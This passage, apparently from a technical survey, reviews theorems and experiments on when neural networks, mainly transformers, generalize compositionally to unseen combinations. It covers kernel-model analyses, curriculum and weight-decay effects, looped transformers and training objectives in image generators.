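$$h(x_1,\dots,x_i) = \omega\left(\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} \psi(x_i, x_j)\right),$$

where $\psi$ compares the current token with each token up to that point, and $\omega$ is a single output layer with a reversible activation function. The true rule must have this form too. The learner must also fit unlimited training data perfectly.

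The main condition is that the training data contain every possible pair of token values at every pair of positions. This is stricter than compositional support, which requires only single values, but data that meet it can still omit most sequences. For example, three positions with ten possible values each give 1,000 sequences. The 100 sequences whose third value is the sum of the first two, modulo 10, are enough to meet the condition. The main theorems concern continuous tokens and restrict the shape of the training support, but Ahuja and Mansouri extend several of their results to discrete tokens.

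Under these assumptions, the model is correct on every sequence made of tokens seen in training, even if the sequence is longer than any in training. Because $\omega$ is invertible, two models with the same outputs must have matching sums inside $\omega$. Changing one earlier token changes only one term of the sum, so the two models' versions of $\psi$ must match on every pair, up to a fixed linear transformation. The sum for a new sequence contains only terms for familiar pairs, so the models also agree on that sequence.

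This argument would fail for a standard transformer, which uses softmax to turn attention scores into weights. Softmax divides each score by a total over all the tokens, so each pair's contribution depends on the rest of the sequence. The model in the proof also has only one attention layer and no layer normalization, which rescales the vectors between layers. Ahuja and Mansouri extend the result to several attention heads and, with further restrictions, to relative position encodings.

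A model with unlimited capacity has no such guarantee, because it could fit the training data and still be wrong on all other inputs, like the lookup table for the additive grid. Ahuja and Mansouri do not establish whether gradient descent would reach such a solution.

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) gives a criterion for when observed facts determine a compositional law in deep linear networks, a simpler kind of network with several layers but no nonlinear functions. The facts can determine the law even if they leave part of the network's representation undetermined.

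### Compositionality as a symmetry of the data

*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2022) defines compositionality as a property of a dataset, without reference to a model. The definition starts from a lexicon, which gives each symbol a type and lists which symbols are equivalent in meaning. A lexicon for SCAN would put "walk" and "jump" in one type and WALK and JUMP in another, and link each verb to its action. A dataset is compositional relative to a lexicon if the types and links in an example are enough to decide whether the example is correct.

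Swapping "walk" with "jump" and WALK with JUMP changes none of the types or links, so it turns any correct example into another correct one. This is essentially the whole proof that such a dataset has lexical symmetry, the property that Patel and colleagues' invented verbs shared.

The exchange must replace each color with the other. Suppose a picture contains one yellow and one green object, so the answer to "How many yellow objects?" is 1. Swapping the two colors in both the picture and the question keeps the answer correct. Changing green to yellow but leaving yellow unchanged produces two yellow objects, so the answer becomes wrong.

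The theorem determines the meaning of "jump twice" given the lexicon, so much depends on where the lexicon comes from. If every symbol had its own type, any dataset would count as compositional, but no words could be swapped. Akyürek and Andreas infer types from shared contexts in the training data, and links from how often symbols occur together. They then add examples made by swapping to the training sets of ordinary recurrent networks and transformers. This gave results on COGS comparable to those of specialized architectures, and the best results at the time on CLEVR-CoGenT, a test of question answering about images.

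These gains come partly from the swapping procedure rather than from compositional generalization by the network, because the added examples can include combinations missing from the original training data. The procedure exchanges only single symbols, so it cannot create examples longer than those already in the training set.

### Why kernel models add up familiar values

When several solutions fit the training data, generalization depends on which one training selects. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyzes this for kernel models, which turn each input into fixed features and train only the weights that combine them into an output. Very wide neural networks can behave almost like kernel models.

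Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. They proved that the output must be a sum of values, with one value for each part and one for each conjunction (set of parts) that occurred together in training. For inputs with two parts,

$$\text{training combination: } f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$
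$$\text{new combination: } f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2).$$

A kernel model's output is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Each training example can contribute only through the parts it shares with the input, and no training example shares both parts of a new pair. The term $f_{12}$, which depends on both parts together, lets the model fit any training set but contributes nothing to the output for a new pair.

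Some rules are therefore out of reach. Suppose that A and C belong to one group, D and F belong to another, and the model should give a high score to pairs from the same group. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, the scores of AC and DF add up to

$$f_1(A) + f_2(C) + f_1(D) + f_2(F),$$

which is also the total for AF and DC. The first two scores cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. An ordering such as "A is greater than C" causes no such problem, because the model can give each item a value and subtract one from the other.

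### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

A kernel model may learn the wrong values even when a sum of familiar values could solve the task. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained models to output the sum of two numbers from −4 to 4, each represented by a symbol, using only pairs in which at least one number was zero. In one example, each single number accounted for 0.4 of the representation's strength, and the pair as a whole for 0.2.

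Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which spreads each answer over all the features. For the training pair (3, 0), the model divides the answer 3 in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the symbol for 3 gets a value of 2 and the conjunction, the feature specific to that pair, gets 1. For (0, 4), the symbol for 4 gets about 2.67. The new pair (3, 4) has no learned conjunction, so the model answers 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 instead of the correct sum, 7. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

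More varied training combinations reduce the leak. If training includes all pairs that contain at least one of $p$ chosen numbers, and those numbers average zero, new answers shrink by the factor

$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S},$$

where $S$ is the strength of a single number. With $S = 0.4$, the factor is 0.67 for $p = 1$ and 0.89 for $p = 4$. In the second case, the model would answer about 6.2 for 3 + 4. A value for the symbol 3 now helps with four training pairs, while a value for any one conjunction still helps with only one. This could also help to explain why Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons struggled with modules that appeared in only about one combination.

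Shortcut bias arises when one part of the input predicts the answer too well in training. In another task, the context determines which of two features gives the correct category.

| First feature indicates | Second feature indicates | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Category 1 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| Category 1 | Category 2 | 1 | 2 | Training |
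| Category 2 | Category 2 | 2 | 2 | Training |
| Category 2 | Category 1 | 2 | 1 | Test |

When training omits the whole last row, the shortcut of always answering 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 is right for two thirds of the training data and wrong for the entire test. Each row stands for nine combinations of feature values, and if training omits only four of those in the last row, the shortcut's training accuracy drops to 9/16. Kernel models got either all or none of the test combinations right. With the whole row missing, they succeeded only if their features represented pairs of parts strongly enough compared with single parts. A much wider range of models succeeded when fewer combinations were missing.

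Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained deep networks on similar tasks, with pictures in place of symbols. They used convolutional networks for handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers for photographs. In all three, predicted sums for new pairs were too close to zero but rose roughly in line with the correct sums. The predictions became more accurate when training covered more combinations. On the context task, the networks did worse than chance when training left out the whole row and better than chance when it included part of the row.

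These results match the theory's main predictions, but they do not show that deep networks can only add up familiar values, because doing so was enough to solve both tasks. The theory also does not predict exact error rates for deep networks, whose features change during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test it on language models.

### Learning long chains from short ones

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved all three kinds of result for a single task. Their transformer must combine facts in the prompt with facts stored in its weights. For example, a prompt might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model must already know that a quarterback plays football. In the formal task, each fact is part of a permutation of $N$ items,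 and the answer for a starting item $x$ is

$$f_\pi(\sigma,x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x).$$

The prompt supplies the permutations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, and the model has to learn the hidden permutations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ in training.

If $k$ is a power of two, a transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can compute the answer exactly. The first layer applies each hidden permutation and the prompt permutation that follows it. Each later layer joins two neighboring stretches of the chain, doubling the length covered. Five layers are therefore enough for a chain with $k = 16$.

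Finding the right weights from full-length chains alone is much harder, because partial knowledge barely improves the answers. Suppose there are five items and a learner has three of the five entries right in every hidden permutation. Its accuracy is 60% for $k = 1$, 25% for $k = 4$ and about 20.001% for $k = 16$, while guessing gives 20%. Once the learner makes an error, the next random permutation in the prompt removes almost any connection to the right answer.

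Wang and colleagues formalized this difficulty as a lower bound for statistical query learners, which learn from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent largely does. These learners need either at least $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or averages accurate to within $N^{-\Omega(k)}$, where $\Omega(k)$ is an exponent that grows at least in proportion to $k$. Under the usual assumption that the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, either the computation or the number of examples must grow exponentially with $k$. Yet about $Nk$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations.

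The researchers proved that gradient descent overcomes the obstacle if training starts with chains of length $k = 1$ and moves on to lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on. The required number of examples grows as $k^4N^6$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $k = 16$ and $N = 5$, that is about a billion before including constant factors, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the data requirement grows than for estimating how much data is needed in practice.

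Mixing all these lengths from the start gives a guarantee of the same order. The layers still learn one after another, because the layers above a given layer get no useful signal and hardly change until that layer has learned its part. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with chains of facts, however, ordering the data helped much more than mixing it. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues' transformer has a separate output layer for each chain length.

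The proof also simplifies the transformer by leaving out feed-forward networks and fixing the value matrices, which control what attention copies, in the pattern that the solution needs. But the researchers trained a standard encoder with feed-forward networks and learned embeddings on chains with $k = 4$. It learned the task from 100,000 examples with $k = 1$, 2 and 4, and failed when all the training examples had $k = 4$.

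### Results from 2026

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved a similar contrast for reinforcement learning. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point. The model writes points one at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward only if it ends on the chain where it started. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can answer in a single step for chains of every length, but a one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing the steps.

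If a fixed share of the training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns to almost always move to the next point, whatever the starting position. The training time this takes grows with the square of the chain length. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behavior hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

The explanation is again that the reward on long examples carries almost no information about whether the individual steps were good. Early in training, the model sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If 20% of steps were jumps, the model would complete five steps without one 33% of the time, but 50 steps only about 0.001% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic models may have faced a similar difficulty when they started directly on composed problems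 with three to five parts.

The theorem covers a one-layer transformer without softmax, in which training changes only the attention matrix and the model starts with a slight bias toward moving forward. Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations. Accuracy on problems of complexity 15 was 52.9% after training only on such problems, 96.2% after training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture that stopped at 10. Training only on very simple problems failed, although the theorem allows a training set made up entirely of short examples.

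Several other results add features of ordinary transformers or training:

- Exoo and colleagues analyze softmax attention followed by a feed-forward network, but assume that the network can already add and that its first attention layer is in place. They show that one gradient update would then mainly teach the second layer to find the number assigned to a variable. In their experiments, the transformer needed about a quarter of all number pairs in training to handle the rest. It also needed at least one problem with two variables for every five with none.
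- *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers several layers. Training gradually hides the written steps, and at each stage one gradient step teaches another layer to do the hidden part internally.
- *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) concerns the choice of training examples for long chains. The ideal distribution consists of short segments that start from the intermediate states found along those chains. If a model gets 0.1% of such segments wrong on average, it will fail on at most 1% of chains with ten segments.
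- *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) treats a broad family of tasks together, but only for one-layer transformers.

### How the theorems compare

The determination theorems cover combinations that training excludes, but they assume that the model already fits the training data. The training theorems analyze gradient descent, but they often allow every combination to appear in training. Wang and colleagues, for example, draw the prompt's permutations uniformly, so their guarantee does not address combinations missing from training, such as those with "jump". Lippl and Stachenfeld analyze both the training process and excluded combinations, but only for models with fixed features.

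| Source | Type of theorem | Training data | Model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedemer and colleagues | Determination | Every part appears and is fully visible across examples | Known rule for combining parts | Correct on all combinations |
| Ahuja and Mansouri | Determination | Every pair of tokens in every pair of positions | One attention layer without softmax | Correct on all combinations and lengths |
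| Akyürek and Andreas | Determination | Types and links decide what is correct | Any, given a lexicon | Swaps produce correct examples |
| Lippl and Stachenfeld | Training | Any set of combinations | Fixed features | New answers are sums of familiar values |
| Wang and colleagues | Representation | No assumption | $\log_2 k + 1$ attention layers | Exact solution exists |
| Wang and colleagues | Training | Only full-length chains | Statistical query learners | Exponential cost |
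| Wang and colleagues | Training | Short and long chains, ordered or mixed | Attention layers with fixed value matrices | Polynomial number of examples |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Training | With or without short chains | One attention layer without softmax | Success with them, almost no learning without them |
| Exoo and colleagues | Training | Additions with one variable | Softmax attention, with addition already learned | One update teaches variable lookup |

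## What architecture and training settings change when the data stay fixed

In several experiments, transformers trained on the same examples differed in how well they handled new combinations, so the training data alone does not decide whether a transformer generalizes compositionally. Some of the changes that mattered were to general settings that carry no information about the task, such as the number of layers, the position encoding, the size of the initial weights and the length of training. Others were components designed for composition, such as the built-in list of verbs in the specialized SCAN network. Sharing weights between layers falls in between, because it makes what the network has learned for one step of a computation available at later steps but does not specify which constituents are interchangeable.

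### Higher scores on the same benchmarks

Kim and Linzen's transformer averaged 35% accuracy on the new combinations in COGS, partly because they stopped training once the loss on ordinary held-out sentences stopped improving. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reran the original code without stopping early, and accuracy rose to 65%. With a different learning rate and scaling of the word and position vectors, it reached 81%. Three ways of scaling the vectors all gave 100% on ordinary sentences but between 62% and 80% on new combinations, so testing on ordinary sentences could not show which was best.

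These gains do not show that the transformer learned new structures, because a model could score 86% on COGS by solving all 18 lexical generalization types and none of the three structural ones.

Relative position encodings and shared weights together raised accuracy on SCAN commands with longer outputs from 30% to 100% when the training outputs had up to 26 tokens. With the original limit of 22 tokens, accuracy was only 20%, and 80% of the test commands required compositions missing from the training set. On the high-compound-divergence splits of Keysers and colleagues' question dataset, every version averaged about 20% accuracy, as in earlier work.

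*Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) reports similarly mixed results across 12 tasks. Changing the position encoding, model size and weight sharing, and adding a mechanism for copying input words, raised average accuracy from 14% to 53%. In models trained on shorter numbers, changing the position encoding alone raised accuracy on adding nine- and ten-digit numbers from 0.5% to 98.8%. But no version exceeded 1.7% on "add jump".

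More layers usually mean more parameters, so Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, made deeper transformers narrower to keep the total constant. They pre-trained each one on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it. Deeper transformers generalized better than shallower ones, even when both predicted text equally well. On COGS, the benefit leveled off after four to six layers and was mostly limited to lexical cases. Even the deepest of the largest models failed on new structures, although the web text must have contained many examples of them.

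### The size of the initial weights

A network's weights start as random numbers, and researchers choose their typical size. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that this choice can determine whether a direct model memorizes pairs of operations or learns to combine the operations.

The transformers received a number from 20 to 100 and two operations, chosen from +5, +1, −2 and −8. Training covered 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and left out −2 with −8 in both orders. No training pair subtracts 10 in total, so the transformers could not use composition equivalence to solve the held-out pairs.

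The researchers drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $d_{in}^{-\gamma}$, where $d_{in}$ is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger $\gamma$ means smaller initial weights. The table gives representative settings with the same weight decay and shows example weight sizes for a layer with 1,024 inputs.

| $\gamma$ | Standard deviation of initial weights | New examples of familiar pairs | New pairs |
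|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/4 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.5 | 1/32 | Good | Poor |
| 0.8 | 1/256 | Good | Good |

Stronger weight decay also moved the transformers toward combining operations. To see how the transformers reached their answers, the researchers blocked the information about the second operation. In the transformers that generalized, 23 + 5 and 27 + 1 then produced similar output vectors, as expected if the network first calculates 28. In those that memorized pairs, the vectors had little in common.

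Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias toward simpler solutions. They tested this by giving some training pairs answers that broke the rule. The more pairs broke it, the longer transformers with small initial weights took to fit the data. Transformers with large initial weights took about the same time regardless, as expected if they were memorizing each pair anyway.

Smaller initial weights also fixed a failure in an image diffusion model. Its training set contained four of the eight combinations of two colors, two shapes and two sizes, and one attribute value appeared in only one of those four. For two new combinations that called for circles, the model drew triangles when trained from the usual initial weights but circles when trained from smaller ones. The rare value resembles the rarely combined modules that Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons had difficulty with,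 so part of that difficulty may depend on training settings.

On COGS, networks trained with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better on new combinations than networks trained with the opposite settings, even when both scored over 99% on familiar combinations. The same was true on SCAN's "turn left" test, which is much easier than "add jump". Zhang, Lin and colleagues warn that small initial weights and strong weight decay may make a network worse at memorizing facts.

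### When weight decay is active

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) used a related task with eight operations. Each operation replaces each of 16 symbols according to a random one-to-one table. A two-layer transformer trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and had to give the result of the other 19 without writing the intermediate symbol. The data and the total amount of weight decay were the same in every row below except the first.

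| Weight decay during 20,000 training steps | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| First 5,000 steps | 15% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| Last 5,000 steps | 74% |
| All steps, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Delaying the first 5,000-step period of weight decay by 400 steps raised accuracy from 15% to 93%. Ali's explanation is that memorization develops faster than the general solution, so very early weight decay shrinks both equally, while later weight decay mainly removes what the network has memorized. The supporting theory covers a simplified linear model, and each figure in the table is an average of only three runs.

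The two studies reached different results on the size of initial weights. Ali's transformers did best with a standard deviation close to $1/\sqrt{d_{in}}$, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$ in the earlier table. With weights about half that size, four of 12 runs failed to exceed 50% on new pairs. Ali trained for a limited time, and smaller initial weights slow the growth of the general solution. The tasks also differ, so neither study gives a value that will work in every setting.

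Ali's result also weakens the claim that direct models cannot compute new functions. Two different pairs of random tables are very unlikely to have the same overall effect, so the new pairs were very probably new functions, and the transformer handled most of them. Direct models had failed on the bijection chains of Ramesh and colleagues and of Pruthi and colleagues, which also combine random tables. Those models had to transform a whole string, whereas Ali's had to look up one symbol and then another, as in a two-hop fact. No one has tested whether a different weight decay schedule would let the models trained on strings succeed. On "add jump", every schedule that Ali tried failed.

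### Using the same layers repeatedly

Standard transformers cannot use an isolated fact as the second step of a chain, while the looped transformers of Zhang and colleagues often could. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra computation in a looped transformer could explain this difference. It used an artificial world of the same size as in the earlier experiments on two-hop facts, again with 5% of the atomic facts isolated.

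A four-layer transformer run once never learned to chain two isolated facts. When the same four layers were run twice, the model learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the data, and running them four times reduced this to about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers run twice and has more parameters, but its accuracy stayed at zero. It identified the bridge entity only in its last layers, too late to look up the second fact.

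Looping also helped models generalize to chains longer than those in training. Kohli and colleagues trained several looped transformers on the same chains of up to 12 facts. One that ran its layers eight times during training handled chains of up to 19 facts when it ran its layers more times during testing. In related experiments, ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not generalize beyond the chain lengths in their training data.

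Results looked much better on an earlier version of the dataset, where looped transformers trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to solve chains of 80. But the last few relations often nearly determined the answer, so the network could ignore the rest. The researchers removed this shortcut by making every relation a one-to-one mapping between entities.

Weight sharing does not guarantee compositional generalization. Five runs of one looped transformer with ordinary initial weights gave very different results on longer chains, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. Kohli and colleagues got more stable results by initializing the output weights of both sublayers in each layer to zero. On a different task, *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports that standard looped transformers learned expressions nested one or two levels deep, but their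 accuracy fell toward chance on slightly deeper ones.

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found another limit. They created two sets of facts with the same relations but different entities, and took all the two-hop training questions from the first set. A looped transformer scored 71.1% on new questions about the first set and 8.3% on questions about the second. The dataset had only two composed examples per atomic fact in the first set, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' experiment, so sparser training data may be partly responsible.

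The transformer had nevertheless learned most of what it needed. After the first pass, it identified the bridge entity almost perfectly, but its internal vector for that entity differed from the one it used when reading the entity's name. When Fu and colleagues mixed the two vectors in about equal parts before the second pass, accuracy on both sets approached 100% without further training. The shared layers already contained the second fact, but the vector from the first pass was a poor input for retrieving it.

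### What the network learns to predict

The training objective can also matter. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared image-generating transformers. In one test, the models trained on photographs of faces covering four of the eight combinations of gender, hair color and smiling, then had to generate the other four.

DiT, which predicts continuous values, produced convincing new combinations, while MaskGIT, which chooses codes from a fixed list, often produced distorted faces. To find the cause, the researchers changed one difference between the models at a time, mainly using images of simple shapes:

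- Changing how DiT converted images into internal codes made little difference by the end of training.
- MAR, which fills in hidden parts of an image like MaskGIT but predicts continuous values, also generalized well.
- GIVT keeps MaskGIT's general approach but replaces the choice of codes with a continuous prediction. This change brought the largest improvement.

The last comparison changed the form of the input as well as the output, so it does not fully isolate the effect of the objective. Farid and colleagues therefore also kept MaskGIT's choice of codes and added a second objective of predicting the network's own continuous vectors for hidden parts of the image. Accuracy on new combinations improved, but not to the level of the continuous models.

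Even DiT depended on its training labels. When the researchers randomly omitted each attribute from the description 10% of the time, DiT usually failed on some new combinations, although the training images were unchanged.

It is unclear how far this applies to language. Farid and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model on two arithmetic rules separately and tested it on both together. It scored 12.3% when it reasoned with continuous vectors and 4.9% when it wrote its reasoning in words. Both scores are low. Choosing outputs from a fixed list also does not always prevent compositional generalization, since the transformers that mastered SCAN with many added verbs chose theirs that way.

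### Which data conditions apply to every network

A data condition can reflect missing information or a weakness of one architecture. When support is disconnected, information is missing because different hyperteachers fit the training data but give different outputs on new tasks. These hyperteachers are the same size, so even a strong preference for simple rules would not favor one over another. Changing the number of layers or the weight decay cannot supply the missing information.

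The failure on isolated second facts comes instead from the standard architecture. The training data fit the rule that any fact can be the second step, while the alternative needs an exception for the isolated 5%. Looped transformers can learn the general rule, but standard transformers need each fact to appear second in some training chain.

Better data can also help a transformer learn to chain facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) changed only the training set of an eight-layer GPT-2-like transformer. The new set repeated each atomic fact with a placeholder token, which moved the fact to the position of the second step in a two-hop question. It added no new two-hop examples. In a small world with 200 entities, the transformer eventually learned to chain isolated facts perfectly.

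Putting only the isolated facts in the new format did not work. The facts already used in two-hop examples had to appear in that format too, which suggests that the transformer needed training data showing that both groups of facts behave alike. Without any two-hop examples, it failed on both groups.

Another architecture can succeed even when the training data alone are not sufficient. The specialized SCAN network solves "add jump" with the help of a built-in list of verbs, and none of the general settings that Ontañón and colleagues or Ali tried could substitute for that list.
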